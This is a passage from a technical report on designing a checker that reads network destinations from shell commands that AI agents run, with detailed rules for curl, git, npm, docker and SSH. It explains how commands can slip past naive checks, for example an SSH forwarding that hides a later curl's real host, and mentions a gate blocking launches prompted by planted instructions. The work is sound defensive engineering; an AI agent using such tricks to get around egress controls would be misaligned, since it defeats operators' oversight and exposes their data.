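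The checker should return "undecided" for anything it can't parse. One simple way to do this is to return a list of commands with a separate field for whether the list is complete. If the checker parses `ssh web1 uptime` but can't parse the next line, it keeps the ssh command and marks the list as incomplete. An empty list means "no programs" only if the checker has parsed the whole string.

Parse failures are easy to mishandle because parsers report them in different ways. Bashlex raises an exception, which a programmer may catch and then carry on with no results. Tree-sitter was designed for editors, where code is often unfinished, so it returns a tree even for faulty text and marks the parts it could not parse. A checker that only collects commands from the tree will miss those marks.

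*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more lenient rule. CARE parses commands with bashlex and looks for dangerous ones, such as commands that delete files or steal secrets. If parsing fails, it refuses the command outright only when the text contains strong signs of danger, and otherwise applies its remaining tests. This rule suits a tool designed to interrupt legitimate work as little as possible, but not an egress check, because a command that sends files to the wrong host can consist entirely of ordinary words.

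### A launch gate for computing clusters

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) combines most of these methods in a gate for agents that run simulations. On a computing cluster, a scheduler distributes jobs over many machines, and agents start the jobs with launcher commands such as `sbatch` and `srun`. The gate checks each launch against the site's limits on programs, machines and running time. Although it controls launches rather than network destinations, it also has to find the programs in a command's text.

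Suppose an agent runs `nice sbatch --nodes=2 job.sh`, and `job.sh` contains:

```
#!/bin/bash
#SBATCH --time=30
srun ./simulate
```

The gate's parser splits the string into simple commands, separates redirections from arguments and removes the wrapper `nice`. It recognises `sbatch` and opens the batch script, the file of commands that the scheduler will run later. Bash ignores the line that starts with `#SBATCH` as a comment, but `sbatch` reads it as an instruction, here a limit of 30 minutes, so a parser that dropped comments would lose it. The gate combines these instructions with the options on the command line, which take precedence. It then parses the rest of the script as shell text and finds `srun ./simulate`. It follows `bash -c`, `source` and executable scripts in the same way, up to a fixed depth.

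The parser records which words contain expansions it has not resolved. The gate blocks a launch if any of these words are among the launcher's arguments, where they could change the size of the job or the program that runs. An egress check can similarly stop only for unknown values that could change a host. It can ignore the build number in the running example because that number cannot change the host.

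The gate also blocks a launch if it finds an unfamiliar option, an unclosed quotation mark, a change to PATH, or scripts nested too deeply. These rules will sometimes block legitimate work. A site can first run the gate in a mode that records every decision but blocks nothing, to learn how often its users write commands the parser can't handle. A developer of an egress check could do the same before letting it block commands.

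For each launch, the gate logs a SHA-256 digest of any batch script, a short value that changes if the file's contents change. An auditor can use the digest to confirm which version the gate read, but logging it does not by itself prevent the script from being changed before the job starts. In Metere's test with 16 agents, the gate blocked all 24 launches prompted by planted instructions and allowed all 108 legitimate ones. This result supports the policy for those launches but provides little evidence of how well the parser handles unusual syntax.

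### The running example as simple commands

The string from the start of the report contains no loops, nested shells or redirections:

```
rsync -az -e "ssh -J bastion.example.com" ./out/ deploy@gpu01:/srv/app/ ; curl -fsS "https://status.example.org/done?build=$BUILD"
```

The semicolon outside the quotation marks separates two simple commands:

| Program | Argument | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| `rsync` | `-az` | Literal |
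| | `-e` | Literal |
| | `ssh -J bastion.example.com` | Literal |
| | `./out/` | Literal |
| | `deploy@gpu01:/srv/app/` | Literal |
| `curl` | `-fsS` | Literal |
| | `https://status.example.org/done?build=` followed by the value of BUILD | Partly known |

The quotation marks around curl's address keep it a single argument whatever BUILD contains. The list includes every program the shell itself will start, but rsync will also start ssh. A checker can detect this only if it is programmed to interpret the argument after rsync's `-e`.

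## Reading network destinations from each program's arguments

In the running example, rsync starts ssh because it treats the word after `-e` as a remote-shell command. In curl, `-e` instead sets the address that a request reports as its referring page, and curl never contacts that address. In wget, which also fetches web addresses, `-e` supplies a line of settings, which may name a proxy. The checker needs a rule for every program it covers because the shell passes each program a plain list of words, and even a perfect syntax tree doesn't show which word is a host.

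Li tested 55 commands in which arguments make familiar inspection tools write a file or start another program. An early version of ShellPlan, without rules for each tool's arguments, allowed 32 of them, while the finished version allowed none. These tests didn't cover network destinations, but a checker that uses only a program's name will miss those too, because they are in the arguments.

### The destination record

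For each destination, the checker returns a record with five fields: host, port, protocol, source and certainty. The source is the words in the command that led to the destination, plus any settings the checker used. The certainty has one of three values:

- **Literal** means that the command text alone determines the destination.
- **Configured** means that it also depends on a settings file, an environment variable or a program's default, any of which could change before the command runs.
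- **Undecided** means that the command may contact a host the checker can't determine.

Two curl commands from earlier sections give these records:

| Field | `curl -fsS "https://status.example.org/done?build=$BUILD"` | `curl -fsS "https://$HOST/health"` |
|---|---|---|
| Host | status.example.org | Unknown |
| Port | 443 | Unknown |
| Protocol | HTTPS | HTTPS |
| Source | The web address | The web address |
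| Certainty | Literal | Undecided |

The port in the last column is unknown because HOST could hold `status.example.org:8443`.

The source should keep the whole address because a company's private repository and a public project may both be on github.com and differ only in the rest of the address. The checker should remove any password from the address before anything logs the record.

### curl and wget

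According to curl's documentation, curl treats everything on its command line that is not an option or an option's argument as a web address. It accepts any number of addresses, in any order among the options. The checker therefore needs a table of curl's options that shows which ones take a value. Consider this command:

```
curl -so status.example.org docs.example.org
```

The *Short options* page of *Everything curl*, the curl project's online book, explains that single-letter options can share a dash, so `-so` means `-s` and `-o`. In `curl -so status.example.org docs.example.org`, `-s` only silences progress messages, but `-o` takes a file name, so curl fetches `docs.example.org` and saves the result in a file called `status.example.org`. A checker that looked for words resembling hosts would list both names, while a search for `https://` would find neither.

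The address in this command has no scheme, the part such as `https://` that names the protocol. curl therefore uses HTTP, unless the host name starts with a prefix that indicates another protocol, such as `ftp.` for FTP. The record is docs.example.org, port 80, HTTP.

Curl also expands some URL patterns itself. In `curl "https://web{1,2}.example.org/"`, the quotation marks stop Bash from expanding the braces, but curl expands them and contacts both web1.example.org and web2.example.org.

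If an address contains a variable, the host is literal only if the fixed text continues past it to a `/`, `?` or `#`. In `https://status.example.org$SUFFIX`, the variable could extend the host name. Even in `https://status.example.org:$PORT/`, the variable could change the host, because a value containing `@` would turn the text before the `@` into a user name and password.

Several options also affect where curl connects. With `--connect-to`, according to curl's *connect-to.d*, a request for one host and port goes to a different host and port, while encryption and the request itself still use the original name. An administrator might use this to test one machine in a group:

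```
curl --connect-to status.example.org:443:node2.example.org:443 https://status.example.org/
```

The connection goes to node2.example.org, so a checker that read only the URL would report the wrong machine. The checker should list both hosts, because the policy may have a rule about either. The `--resolve` option supplies an IP address for a name. Curl can also read options from the user's `.curlrc` or from a file named with `-K`, so the checker has to read that file too.

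A checker needs a separate option table for wget. In `curl -O https://docs.example.org/a.html`, `-O` takes no value and makes curl save the file under its remote name. In `wget -O a.html https://docs.example.org/`, `-O` takes a file name. If the checker applied curl's table to wget, it would report a host called `a.html`. Wget can also read addresses from a file with `-i`. The `-r` option makes it download linked pages, but only from the same host unless the command also contains `-H`.

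### Git, package managers, containers and cloud storage

Many other commands contain no web address. The table gives a starting rule for some common ones. SSH-based tools need separate treatment because one command can involve several SSH hosts.

| Program | Words that name a destination | Usual default | Settings to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git` | An address or remote name after `clone`, `fetch`, `pull` or `push` | The current branch's remote, often `origin` | Git configuration |
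| `npm` | `--registry`, or an address in place of a package name | registry.npmjs.org | `.npmrc` files, `npm_config_registry` |
| `pip` | `--index-url`, `--extra-index-url`, `--find-links`, or an address in place of a package name | pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org | `pip.conf`, `PIP_INDEX_URL`, requirements files |
| `docker` | The start of an image name | Docker Hub | `DOCKER_HOST`, registry mirrors |
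| `aws s3` | `s3://` addresses, `--endpoint-url` | Amazon's storage service | Region and endpoint |
| `gcloud storage` | `gs://` addresses | storage.googleapis.com | Endpoint |

Package managers often get packages from several sources. Suppose an agent runs `npm install @acme/ui` and the project's `.npmrc` file contains `@acme:registry=https://npm.example.com/`. npm gets this package from npm.example.com, but it gets any dependencies outside the `@acme` scope from the default registry. Adding `--registry` to the command changes only that default, so `@acme/ui` still comes from npm.example.com.

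Packages can also run code during installation, and that code can contact any host. The checker should add an undecided record unless the command turns install scripts off, as npm's `--ignore-scripts` does. Asking a person about each of these records would interrupt almost every installation. With an egress proxy, it makes more sense to let the gate check the registries and leave the scripts' connections to the proxy.

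**Container tools** download images, which are packaged file systems containing the programs to run. In an image name, the text before the first slash is a registry host if it contains a dot or a colon, or is `localhost`. `docker pull registry.example.com:5000/team/app` therefore contacts registry.example.com on port 5000, while `docker pull team/app` uses Docker Hub.

Downloading an image from Docker Hub involves several hosts, including registry-1.docker.io for the image's description, auth.docker.io for an access token and usually a delivery host for the data. *Recipe Security Scan*, from StepSecurity, a company that monitors automated builds, logs one run with 15 outbound destinations. Three belong to Docker Hub, including the delivery host production.cloudflare.docker.com. The log doesn't show which command caused those connections. A checker's source field would add that information.

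The `docker` command normally sends a request to a background service, which downloads the image. `DOCKER_HOST` can point the command to a service on another machine. In that case, the checker has to list both that machine and the registry.

**Cloud storage** commands name a bucket, a container for files that belongs to one customer. If the configured region is eu-west-1, `aws s3 cp report.pdf s3://acme-reports/` normally contacts acme-reports.s3.eu-west-1.amazonaws.com. Google's tool usually contacts storage.googleapis.com for every customer and sends the bucket's name inside the encrypted request, so a proxy that sees only the host can't distinguish the company's bucket from a stranger's. The command text does contain the name, so the checker can keep it in the source field.

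### Resolving "git push origin"

Suppose that an agent runs `git push origin` in a repository whose configuration contains:

```
[remote "origin"]
    url = https://git.example.com/team/app.git
    pushurl = work:team/app.git
```

The user's own Git configuration contains:

```
[url "https://git.example.org/"]
    insteadOf = work:
```

The checker resolves the command in these steps:

1. It finds the repository from the directory in which the command will run. A `-C` option or an earlier `cd` in the string can change that directory.
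2. It looks up the remote `origin`. Because this is a push, Git uses `pushurl`, and it would use `url` only if `pushurl` were missing. If there are several push addresses, Git pushes to all of them.
3. It applies the rewriting rule. The address `work:team/app.git` starts with `work:`, so Git replaces that part and gets `https://git.example.org/team/app.git`.
4. It returns a record for git.example.org, port 443, HTTPS, with the certainty "configured". The source lists `origin` and both settings.

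A checker that read only `url` would have reported git.example.com, which this repository uses for downloads. A checker that ignored the rewriting rule would have reported an SSH connection to a machine called `work`, because Git normally treats an address of that form as SSH.

The command `git remote get-url --push --all origin` looks up the push URLs for `origin` and applies Git's URL rewriting rules without contacting the server, so a checker can run it instead of reimplementing those rules. The checker must run it in the same directory and environment as the push, and the result is valid only if nothing changes the configuration before the push. In `git remote set-url --push origin "$URL" && git push origin`, the first command changes the address after the checker has read it. Unless the checker can follow that change, the push is undecided.

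Other settings can add destinations. A pre-push hook is a script that Git runs before it sends anything, and it can contact any host. Git LFS, an extension for large files, uses such a hook to upload them, sometimes to a different server. Before Li's ShellPlan starts any git command, it reads the configuration with fixed queries and continues only if every setting in the repository is on an allowlist, which excludes hooks and custom SSH commands.

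### Proxies and redirects

A proxy set in an environment variable changes where a program connects without changing the command. According to Everything curl's *Proxy environment variables*, curl looks for a variable named after the scheme, such as `https_proxy`, then for `ALL_PROXY` if there is none. It bypasses the proxy for hosts listed in `NO_PROXY`. An entry of `.example.com` covers www.example.com but not nonexample.com, and a single asterisk covers every host.

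Curl also accepts these names in capitals, except `HTTP_PROXY`. Some web servers turn a visitor's request headers into environment variables for the scripts they run, so a `Proxy` header would become `HTTP_PROXY`. If curl accepted that name, a visitor could choose the proxy for a script's requests. When only `HTTP_PROXY` is set, curl therefore contacts an `http://` address directly, and a checker that ignored letter case would wrongly report a proxy.

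When a proxy applies, the checker should return one record for the proxy and another for the final host. The agent's machine connects only to the proxy, but the data goes on to the final host.

A redirect is a server's answer that tells a program to fetch a different address. Parsing the command can't reveal that address, because the server chooses it after the command has started. But the checker can determine whether the program would follow a redirect. Curl follows redirects with `-L`, and wget follows them by default. Git by default follows a redirect only on its first request to a remote. The curl command in the running example has no `-L`, so it will contact only status.example.org even if that server redirects it. When `-L` is present, the checker should add an undecided record that gives the option as its source.

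### Writing each host in one form

The same host can appear in a command in several spellings, and a policy that lists one of them has to match the others. The checker therefore normalises every address, which means converting it to one standard form:

| Part | As written | Result |
|---|---|---|
| User name | `https://docs.example.org@status.example.org/` | Host status.example.org |
| Default port | `https://status.example.org/` | Port 443 |
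| Letter case | `HTTPS://Status.Example.ORG/` | HTTPS, host status.example.org |
| Trailing dot | `https://status.example.org./` | Host status.example.org |
| International name | `https://bücher.example/` | Host xn--bcher-kva.example |
| IPv6 address | `https://[2001:DB8:0:0:0:0:0:1]/` | Host 2001:db8::1 |

In the first row, docs.example.org is a user name, although someone skimming the command may take it for the host. curl's documentation discourages putting user names and passwords in addresses because people then pass passwords around in plain text.

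A trailing dot marks a complete domain name. Without it, some systems add the company's domain to a short name, so `status` may refer to status.example.com on one network and a different machine on another. The checker should mark such a name "configured", even though it appears literally in the command.

The domain name system stores international names using only ASCII letters, digits and hyphens. Converting a name to this form also reveals lookalike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin one. But programs don't all convert names in the same way. An older standard changes "ß" to "ss", while a newer one keeps it as a separate letter, so the same text can lead two programs to different hosts. The checker must use the same conversion rules as the program or return "undecided".

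IPv6 addresses contain colons, so a URL puts them in square brackets to separate them from the port. The checker shortens runs of zeros and uses lower-case letters. An address for use only on the local network may also include the name of a network interface, such as `eth0` in curl's example `http://[fe80::3%25eth0]/`. The checker should keep this name because the same address can belong to different machines on different interfaces.

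A standard URL library may parse an address differently from the program that uses it. According to Everything curl's *Scheme*, curl accepts some addresses with the wrong number of slashes. In the last section, the tokenizer shell-quote dropped an undefined variable and left `https:///health`. A strict library would find no host there, but curl would try to contact a machine called `health`. Marking a malformed address "undecided" is safer than guessing its host.

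### Options the checker does not know

Suppose a future version of curl adds a `--via` option, and an agent writes `curl --via status.example.org docs.example.org`. Curl fetches only docs.example.org if the option takes a value, and both addresses if it doesn't. The checker should keep both hosts as possible destinations but mark the result as undecided, because the option might also change where curl connects, as `--connect-to` does, or its value might be a file of further addresses.

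Existing options can also gain new meanings. According to curl's documentation, since version 8.13.0 `--url @list.txt` has made curl read its addresses from the file `list.txt`. A checker whose table came from an older manual would treat the value of `--url` as an address and report `@list.txt` as a host. The manual for version 8.8.0 includes a warning that it may not fully describe later versions, so the checker should compare its table's version with that of the installed program.

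Curl has more than 200 options, but agents use only a few of them often. A developer can start by handling those and return "undecided" for the rest. Li's approach is similar, with the gate referring any option outside the approved forms to a person. A checker should also return "undecided" for any program missing from its table, because that program might contact any host. Even `wc` therefore needs an explicit rule that it contacts no host.

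### Copilot CLI and goose

GitHub's Copilot CLI uses none of these per-program rules to find web addresses. It only searches the text of certain commands with regular expressions. GitHub documents that this search misses some addresses, such as those in configuration files. The missed addresses include the one that `git push origin` pushes to and that of the registry `npm install` uses. A user can block `git push` with a separate rule, but that rule blocks pushes to every remote.

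The check requires separate approval for HTTP and HTTPS, which fits the protocol field of a destination record. According to GitHub's *allowing tools*, a permanent approval adds the address's domain to the user's settings and applies in all later sessions, whereas some other saved approvals apply only in one repository or directory. A person who permanently approves a download from a file-sharing site therefore also approves later uploads to it from any project.

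Searching for text patterns can also raise false alarms. grith's *8. Command structure analysis* describes a tool that scores commands for risk partly by matching patterns such as a pipe into curl. In its sample output for one such command, another filter reports a web address with an embedded user name and password, although the address has neither. The command's only `@` is in the option `-d @-`, which tells curl to send its input as the request's data. A rule for curl's options would have identified the `@` as part of that option.

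The open-source agent goose reportedly has an egress inspector that recognises web, git, storage, SSH and publishing targets in commands and logs them without blocking anything. The goose documentation describes an optional macOS sandbox that sends outbound traffic through a proxy, which blocks connections to unapproved domains.

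## Finding every SSH host a command refers to

One SSH command can involve several machines:

```
ssh -J bastion.example.com -L 8080:wiki.example.com:80 gpu01
```

The three hosts in it have different roles:

- gpu01 is the **final host**, the machine that ssh logs in to.
- bastion.example.com is a **jump host** on the way there.
- wiki.example.com is a **forwarding target**, a machine that other programs can reach through the SSH connection.

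For SSH, the destination record also needs fields for the host's role and the machine that opens the connection to it. A firewall on the agent's machine handles only the connections that machine opens, which in this example means the connection to bastion.example.com.

The checker builds the set of hosts in five steps:

1. Separate ssh's options from the host name and from any command for the remote machine.
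2. Look up the host name in the SSH configuration. This gives the final host's real name and port, and possibly jump hosts and forwardings that the command doesn't mention.
3. If there are jump hosts, treat the last one as the host of a separate ssh command that has the earlier ones as its jump hosts. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for that command until no jump host is left.
4. Add the forwarding targets.
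5. Parse any proxy command and any remote command as command strings, and add the destinations of the programs in them.

Other tools, such as scp, rsync and git, start ssh themselves. For these, the checker works out which ssh commands the tool would run and then follows the same steps. Whenever a step fails, the checker adds an undecided record.

### Options, host and remote command

In the manual from OpenBSD, 22 of ssh's options take a value. The checker's option table needs all of them, but only some affect the result:

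| Options | Value | Effect on the set of hosts |
|---|---|---|
| `-J` | Jump hosts | Adds jump hosts |
| `-L`, `-R`, `-D`, `-W` | Ports and hosts to forward | Adds forwarding targets |
| `-w` | Network devices to join in a tunnel | May open a route to a whole network |
| `-o` | Any setting from the configuration file | May change anything |
| `-F`, `-P` | A configuration file, or a tag that selects parts of one | May change anything |
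| `-p`, `-l` | Port, user name | Changes the port, or selects other settings |
| `-S`, `-O` | The socket of an open connection, or an instruction to it | May reuse a connection |
| `-B`, `-b`, `-c`, `-E`, `-e`, `-I`, `-i`, `-m`, `-Q` | Local addresses, keys, ciphers, log files and so on | None |

The host can take the form `[user@]host` or `ssh://[user@]host[:port]`. Only the second form can include a port, so `ssh web1:2222` does not connect to port 2222 on web1.

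Some details are clear only from ssh's source code, of which Tangled's *jcs's openbsd hax* contains a developer's copy. A user name may contain an `@`, so ssh takes the text after the last `@` as the host. If the command gives the port twice, ssh keeps the first one. Options may also come after the host:

- In `ssh gpu01 -J bastion.example.com uptime`, ssh reads `-J` as its own option and uses the jump host.
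- In `ssh gpu01 uptime -J bastion.example.com`, the word `uptime` begins the remote command, so `-J` and the name after it are arguments for uptime.
- In `ssh -- gpu01 -J bastion.example.com`, the `--` ends ssh's options, and everything after gpu01 belongs to the remote command.

A checker that stopped looking for options at the host would miss the jump host in the first command.

The `-o` option accepts settings in the format of the configuration file. According to *ssh_config(5)*, the manual page for that file, a setting's name can be followed by a space or an equals sign, and its letter case doesn't matter. `-o ProxyJump=bastion.example.com`, `-o "proxyjump bastion.example.com"` and `-J bastion.example.com` therefore all select the same jump host. The `HostName` setting replaces the destination host, so `ssh -o HostName=web2.example.com web1` connects to web2.example.com.

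### Jump hosts and proxy commands

A `-J` value can list several jump hosts with commas between them, each with its own user name and port. ssh visits them in order. Consider this command:

```
ssh -J ops@outer.example.com:2222,inner gpu01
```

According to the source code, ssh handles jump hosts by starting another ssh process on the same machine. Here it runs roughly this command:

```
ssh -J ops@outer.example.com:2222 -W '[gpu01]:22' inner
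```

The `-W` option makes the server, here inner, connect to gpu01 and pass the data through. This second ssh process still has a jump host, so it starts a third, which connects to outer.example.com. Only the third process opens a network connection from the agent's machine.

Each process reads the configuration for its own host. If the configuration gives outer.example.com a jump host, ssh uses that one too, even though the command doesn't mention it, so the checker has to look up every jump host separately. The checker should apply the `-o` settings only to the final host, because ssh doesn't pass them to the new process. ssh does pass on a configuration file named with `-F`.

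Jump hosts in the configuration can also form a loop. ssh stops with an error if a host is its own jump host, but this test compares only one pair of hosts at a time and would miss two hosts that are each other's jump host. A checker that follows jump hosts therefore needs a depth limit.

Instead of a jump host, the user can set `ProxyCommand`, a command that ssh runs to reach the server. The manual's example sends the connection through a web proxy:

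```
ProxyCommand /usr/bin/nc -X connect -x 192.0.2.0:8080 %h %p
```

ssh replaces `%h` and `%p` with the final host and its port, and then passes the text to the user's shell. The checker can do the same replacement and parse the result as a nested command string. With a rule for nc, a general tool for opening connections, it would list 192.0.2.0 on port 8080 as the proxy. The manual says that the command "can be basically anything", so the checker will often have to return "undecided".

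If both a jump host and a proxy command apply, ssh uses the one it finds first. It reads the command line before the configuration files, so a `-J` option overrides a `ProxyCommand` in a file. The value `none` turns either setting off. A checker without a rule for `none` would read `-o ProxyJump=none` as a jump host called `none`, when ssh actually connects directly.

### Port forwarding

Forwarding lets programs on one side of an SSH connection reach hosts from the other side. The options differ in which machine opens the new connection:

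| Option | Host that programs can reach | Machine that opens the connection |
|---|---|---|
| `-L 8080:wiki.example.com:80` | wiki.example.com, port 80 | The SSH server |
| `-W wiki.example.com:80` | wiki.example.com, port 80 | The SSH server |
| `-D 1080` | Any host | The SSH server |
| `-R 8080:wiki.example.com:80` | wiki.example.com, port 80 | The agent's machine |
| `-R 1080` | Any host | The agent's machine |

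With `-D`, and with `-R` when it has only a port, ssh acts as a general proxy and each program that uses it sets its own destination, so the checker can only return "undecided". `-R` also works in the opposite direction from the others, letting programs on the server reach hosts through the agent's machine. It can therefore expose an internal web page to an outside server without the agent sending anything itself.

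A forwarding can disguise the destination of a later command in the same string:

```
ssh -f -N -L 8080:wiki.example.com:80 bastion.example.com ; curl http://localhost:8080/
```

The first command opens the forwarding and stays in the background. The second sends its request to wiki.example.com, although it appears to contact only the agent's own machine. If the checker keeps a list of the local ports that ssh commands forward, it can add wiki.example.com to curl's record. This doesn't help if the user opened the forwarding an hour earlier, because the string then contains only the curl command.

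The SSH server looks up the name of a forwarding target, so `localhost` in `ssh -N -L 5432:localhost:5432 db1` means db1, not the agent's machine. Similarly, the last jump host looks up the name of the final host, so `gpu01` may refer to a different machine there than on the agent's own network.

### SSH aliases

An SSH alias is a short name that the configuration maps to a real host and its settings. In an example from Oracle's *Using ProxyJump For Access Through a Jump Host*, the user types only `ssh myremotehost`, so neither of the real hostnames appears in the command. The configuration maps `myremotehost` to internal.example.com and sets its jump host to `myjumphost`, which is itself an alias for jumphost.example.com.

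ssh reads settings from the command line, then from the user's file `~/.ssh/config`, then from a file for the whole system. For most settings it keeps the first value it finds, but it goes on reading, so one host can get its settings from several blocks:

```
Host gpu01
    HostName gpu01.int.example.com

Host gpu01 gpu02
    HostName spare.int.example.com
    ProxyJump bastion.example.com
```

For `ssh gpu01`, ssh takes the real name from the first block and the jump host from the second. A checker that stopped at the first matching block would miss bastion.example.com, and one that let later values override earlier ones would report the wrong final host. ssh normally compares these blocks with the name as typed, so `ssh gpu01.int.example.com` matches neither block, and ssh tries to reach the same machine without the jump host.

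The SSH configuration can also apply to complete domain names, so a `Host status.example.org` block can send the connection elsewhere. The checker should therefore mark every SSH host as "configured" unless the command turns the configuration off with `-F none`.

Other features make the files harder to read:

- **Include** adds the contents of other files. Their names can contain wildcards and environment variables, and an `Include` inside a block applies only when that block does.
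- **Match** starts a block with more general conditions than a host name, such as the local user, the network the machine is on or the result of a command.
- **Canonical names** let ssh complete a short name. If `CanonicalizeHostname` is on, ssh tries the suffixes in `CanonicalDomains` and looks up the results in DNS. It then reads the configuration again with the complete name, which may match further blocks.

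The manual warns that a network address is often not a trustworthy condition, because the network itself may assign it. The laptop may also move to another network after the checker runs but before SSH connects. Hostname canonicalization raises a similar problem because its result depends on DNS. It is off by default and, when on, normally applies only to direct connections.

### What `ssh -G` resolves and what it can run

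A checker can run `ssh -G` instead of reimplementing all of these rules. According to OpenBSD, this command prints the configuration after evaluating the `Host` and `Match` blocks, and then exits. With the two blocks above, `ssh -G gpu01` prints gpu01.int.example.com as the host name and bastion.example.com as the jump host. It does not look up the jump host's own settings, so the checker also has to run `ssh -G bastion.example.com`.

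However, `ssh -G` can run commands while evaluating the configuration. `Match exec` runs a command in the user's shell and applies the block if the command succeeds (*ssh_config(5)*). A developer might use it to add a jump host only when a script detects that the company's VPN is off. `ssh -G` has to run the script to evaluate such a block, although its description in the manual doesn't mention this. Other settings that run local commands, such as `ProxyCommand` and `LocalCommand`, do so only when ssh connects.

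`ssh -G` can also use the network. In the source code, the option only sets a flag, and ssh still reads the configuration and completes the host name. If host name canonicalization is on, ssh sends DNS queries that contain the name from the command. Like any name lookup, these queries can leak data, in this case before the command gate has made its decision.

A gate that ran `ssh -G` on every command might therefore run code from a file that the agent wrote. The risk is greatest with `-F`, which lets the command choose the configuration file. There are several ways to avoid this:

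- The checker reads the files first, following every `Include`. It runs `ssh -G` only if it finds no `Match exec` and no canonical names, and otherwise returns "undecided".
- The checker runs `ssh -G` in a sandbox with no network and no permission to change files. This contains the commands, but a script that tests for a VPN may give a different answer there than it will when the agent's command runs.
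- An administrator writes a configuration file that the agent can't change, and the gate adds it to each ssh command with `-F`. ssh then ignores the user's and the system's files and passes the option on to the processes for jump hosts.

The last method is the most reliable because the check and the connection use the same settings. However, the administrator has to maintain the file, and users' own aliases stop working for the agent. If that is unacceptable, reading the files first is safer than a sandbox alone.

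The checker also has to give `ssh -G` the same relevant arguments as the real command, including the remote command. *ssh_config* (Ylonen, 2025) documents a newer version of the configuration file in which a `Match` block can test the remote command and the session type, so `ssh web1` and `ssh web1 uptime` can lead to different machines. For a file transfer, the remote command is the name `sftp`, so a plain `ssh -G web1` may print the wrong settings for `scp report.txt web1:`.

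### scp and sftp

scp copies files over SSH. OpenBSD's *scp* lists two forms for a remote file, `[user@]host:[path]` and `scp://[user@]host[:port][/path]`. Any word without a host refers to a local file. A local file name that contains a colon is ambiguous, and in `scp report:v2.txt web1:/srv/`, scp would look for a machine called report. Writing the name as `./report:v2.txt` avoids this.

An scp command can have several sources, each on a different machine, and the target can be remote too. For example:

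```
scp web1:log.txt web2:log.txt
```

By default, the agent's machine connects to both hosts and passes the data from one to the other, so both connections pass through a local firewall. With `-R`, scp connects only to web1 and runs a second scp there, which connects to web2. That second connection doesn't pass through the local firewall, and web1's configuration determines which host the name web2 refers to.

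This default has changed. According to an older scp manual in Android's source code, the data goes directly between the two remote hosts unless the command contains `-3`. A checker that supports both old and new versions of scp can return the same two host names for either, but it has to look up the installed version to determine which machine opens the connection to web2.

sftp, an interactive program for transferring files, connects to one host. It can read its instructions from a file named with `-b`, and a line in that file that starts with `!` runs a command on the local machine. The checker has to parse those lines as shell commands.

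The three programs share many option letters but use them differently:

| Option | ssh | scp | sftp |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-p` | Port | Keeps file times, takes no value | Keeps file times, takes no value |
| `-P` | Configuration tag | Port | Port |
| `-l` | User name | Bandwidth limit | Bandwidth limit |
| `-R` | Remote forwarding | Direct copy between remote hosts, takes no value | Number of requests at a time |
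| `-S` | Socket of an open connection | Program to use in place of ssh | Program to use in place of ssh |

If a checker applied ssh's table to `scp -p web1:log.txt web2:log.txt`, it would mistake `web1:log.txt` for a port number and report only web2. In scp and sftp, `-S` names a program that could do anything, so the result is undecided unless that program is ssh itself.

scp passes `-J`, `-F` and `-o` on to ssh. It also turns off every port forwarding, as does sftp, so the checker can ignore forwardings in the configuration for these two programs.

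### rsync and Git over SSH

rsync builds an ssh command from its `-e` option and the remote file name. For the running example, it runs approximately this:

```
ssh -J bastion.example.com -l deploy gpu01 rsync --server … /srv/app/
```

The checker can build the first part in the same way and process it like any other ssh command. It also has to recognise `-e` in combined options, since people often write `rsync -avze "ssh -p 2222"`. rsync splits the `-e` value at spaces itself, without a shell, so a semicolon or a variable in it has no special meaning at that point.

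If the host is followed by two colons, as in `web1::files`, or the address starts with `rsync://`, rsync normally connects to an rsync server on port 873 without SSH. If the command contains `-e`, the double-colon form uses SSH. Unlike scp, rsync can't copy between two remote machines.

Git uses SSH for addresses such as `ssh://git@git.example.com/team/app.git` and `git@git.example.com:team/app.git`. After the checker finds a remote's address in Git's configuration, it still has to look up the host in the SSH configuration, because the host may be an alias. Developers with two accounts on one Git server often create an alias for each, so that ssh uses the right key. If a remote's address is `git-work:team/app.git`, the destination is the host that the SSH configuration specifies for `git-work`.

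Git can also use a different ssh command, as in:

```
GIT_SSH_COMMAND="ssh -J bastion.example.com" git push origin
```

Here the jump host appears only in a variable assignment, which a checker may discard once it has found the program name. If `GIT_SSH_COMMAND` is not set, Git uses `core.sshCommand` if that is set, and otherwise `GIT_SSH`. Git passes the values of `GIT_SSH_COMMAND` and `core.sshCommand` to a shell, so the checker has to parse them as command strings. Rsync does not pass its `-e` value to a shell, even though the values usually look similar.

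### Extractors that return one host

Some programs already extract a host from SSH commands, but for less demanding purposes. color-ssh, which runs ssh for the user, extracts the final host "for logging or vault lookups", according to a comment in Docs.rs' *ssh_args.rs*. The code skips all options, including the values of the 22 options that take one, and returns the first remaining word. If that word contains an `@`, the code returns only the text after the first `@`.

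The table compares its results with what a policy needs, assuming that the configuration changes nothing:

| Command | Result in color-ssh | Hosts a policy needs |
|---|---|---|
| `ssh -p 2222 web1` | web1 | web1 |
| `ssh -J bastion.example.com gpu01` | gpu01 | bastion.example.com, gpu01 |
| `ssh -L 8080:wiki.example.com:80 web1` | web1 | web1, wiki.example.com |
| `ssh -o HostName=web2.example.com web1` | web1 | web2.example.com |
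| `ssh -vp 2222 web1` | 2222 | web1 |

In the last row, the code doesn't split `-vp` into `-v` and `-p`, so it mistakes the port number for the host. This is a minor problem in a log. For the second and third rows, returning only one host is right for a log, because someone searching for a session will look for the machine they logged in to.

A refusing gate, however, would allow the fourth command if web1 were on the allowlist, even though the connection goes to web2.example.com. Fixing how the code handles combined options wouldn't help, because a function that returns one host can't also report a jump host or a forwarding target.

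scp is harder to handle than ssh because it has no equivalent of `ssh -G`. In a discussion on the OpenSSH mailing list, Jochen Bern wished for a way to get the host names "without entirely duplicating scp's command line parsing". Pennock (2022), in *effect scp -O (use legacy SCP procotol) per host in .ssh/config?*, answered him with two scripts that do duplicate it, one for ssh and one for scp. He uses them to choose keys and window titles for different hosts, and warns that they probably still contain bugs.

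His ssh script uses a copy of ssh's option list from April 2022, in which `-P` takes no value. `-P` now takes a configuration tag, so for `ssh -P work web1` the script would return `work` as the host. The scp script looks for only one remote host, and its logic was not designed for two, according to a comment in the script. This is tolerable for choosing a key, but an egress check based on the script would miss web2 when a command copies from web1 to web2.

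### The running example and the local firewall

With the configuration shown earlier for gpu01, the checker returns two SSH records for the running example:

| Field | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Host | bastion.example.com | gpu01.int.example.com |
| Port | 22 | 22 |
| Protocol | SSH | SSH |
| Role | Jump host | Final host |
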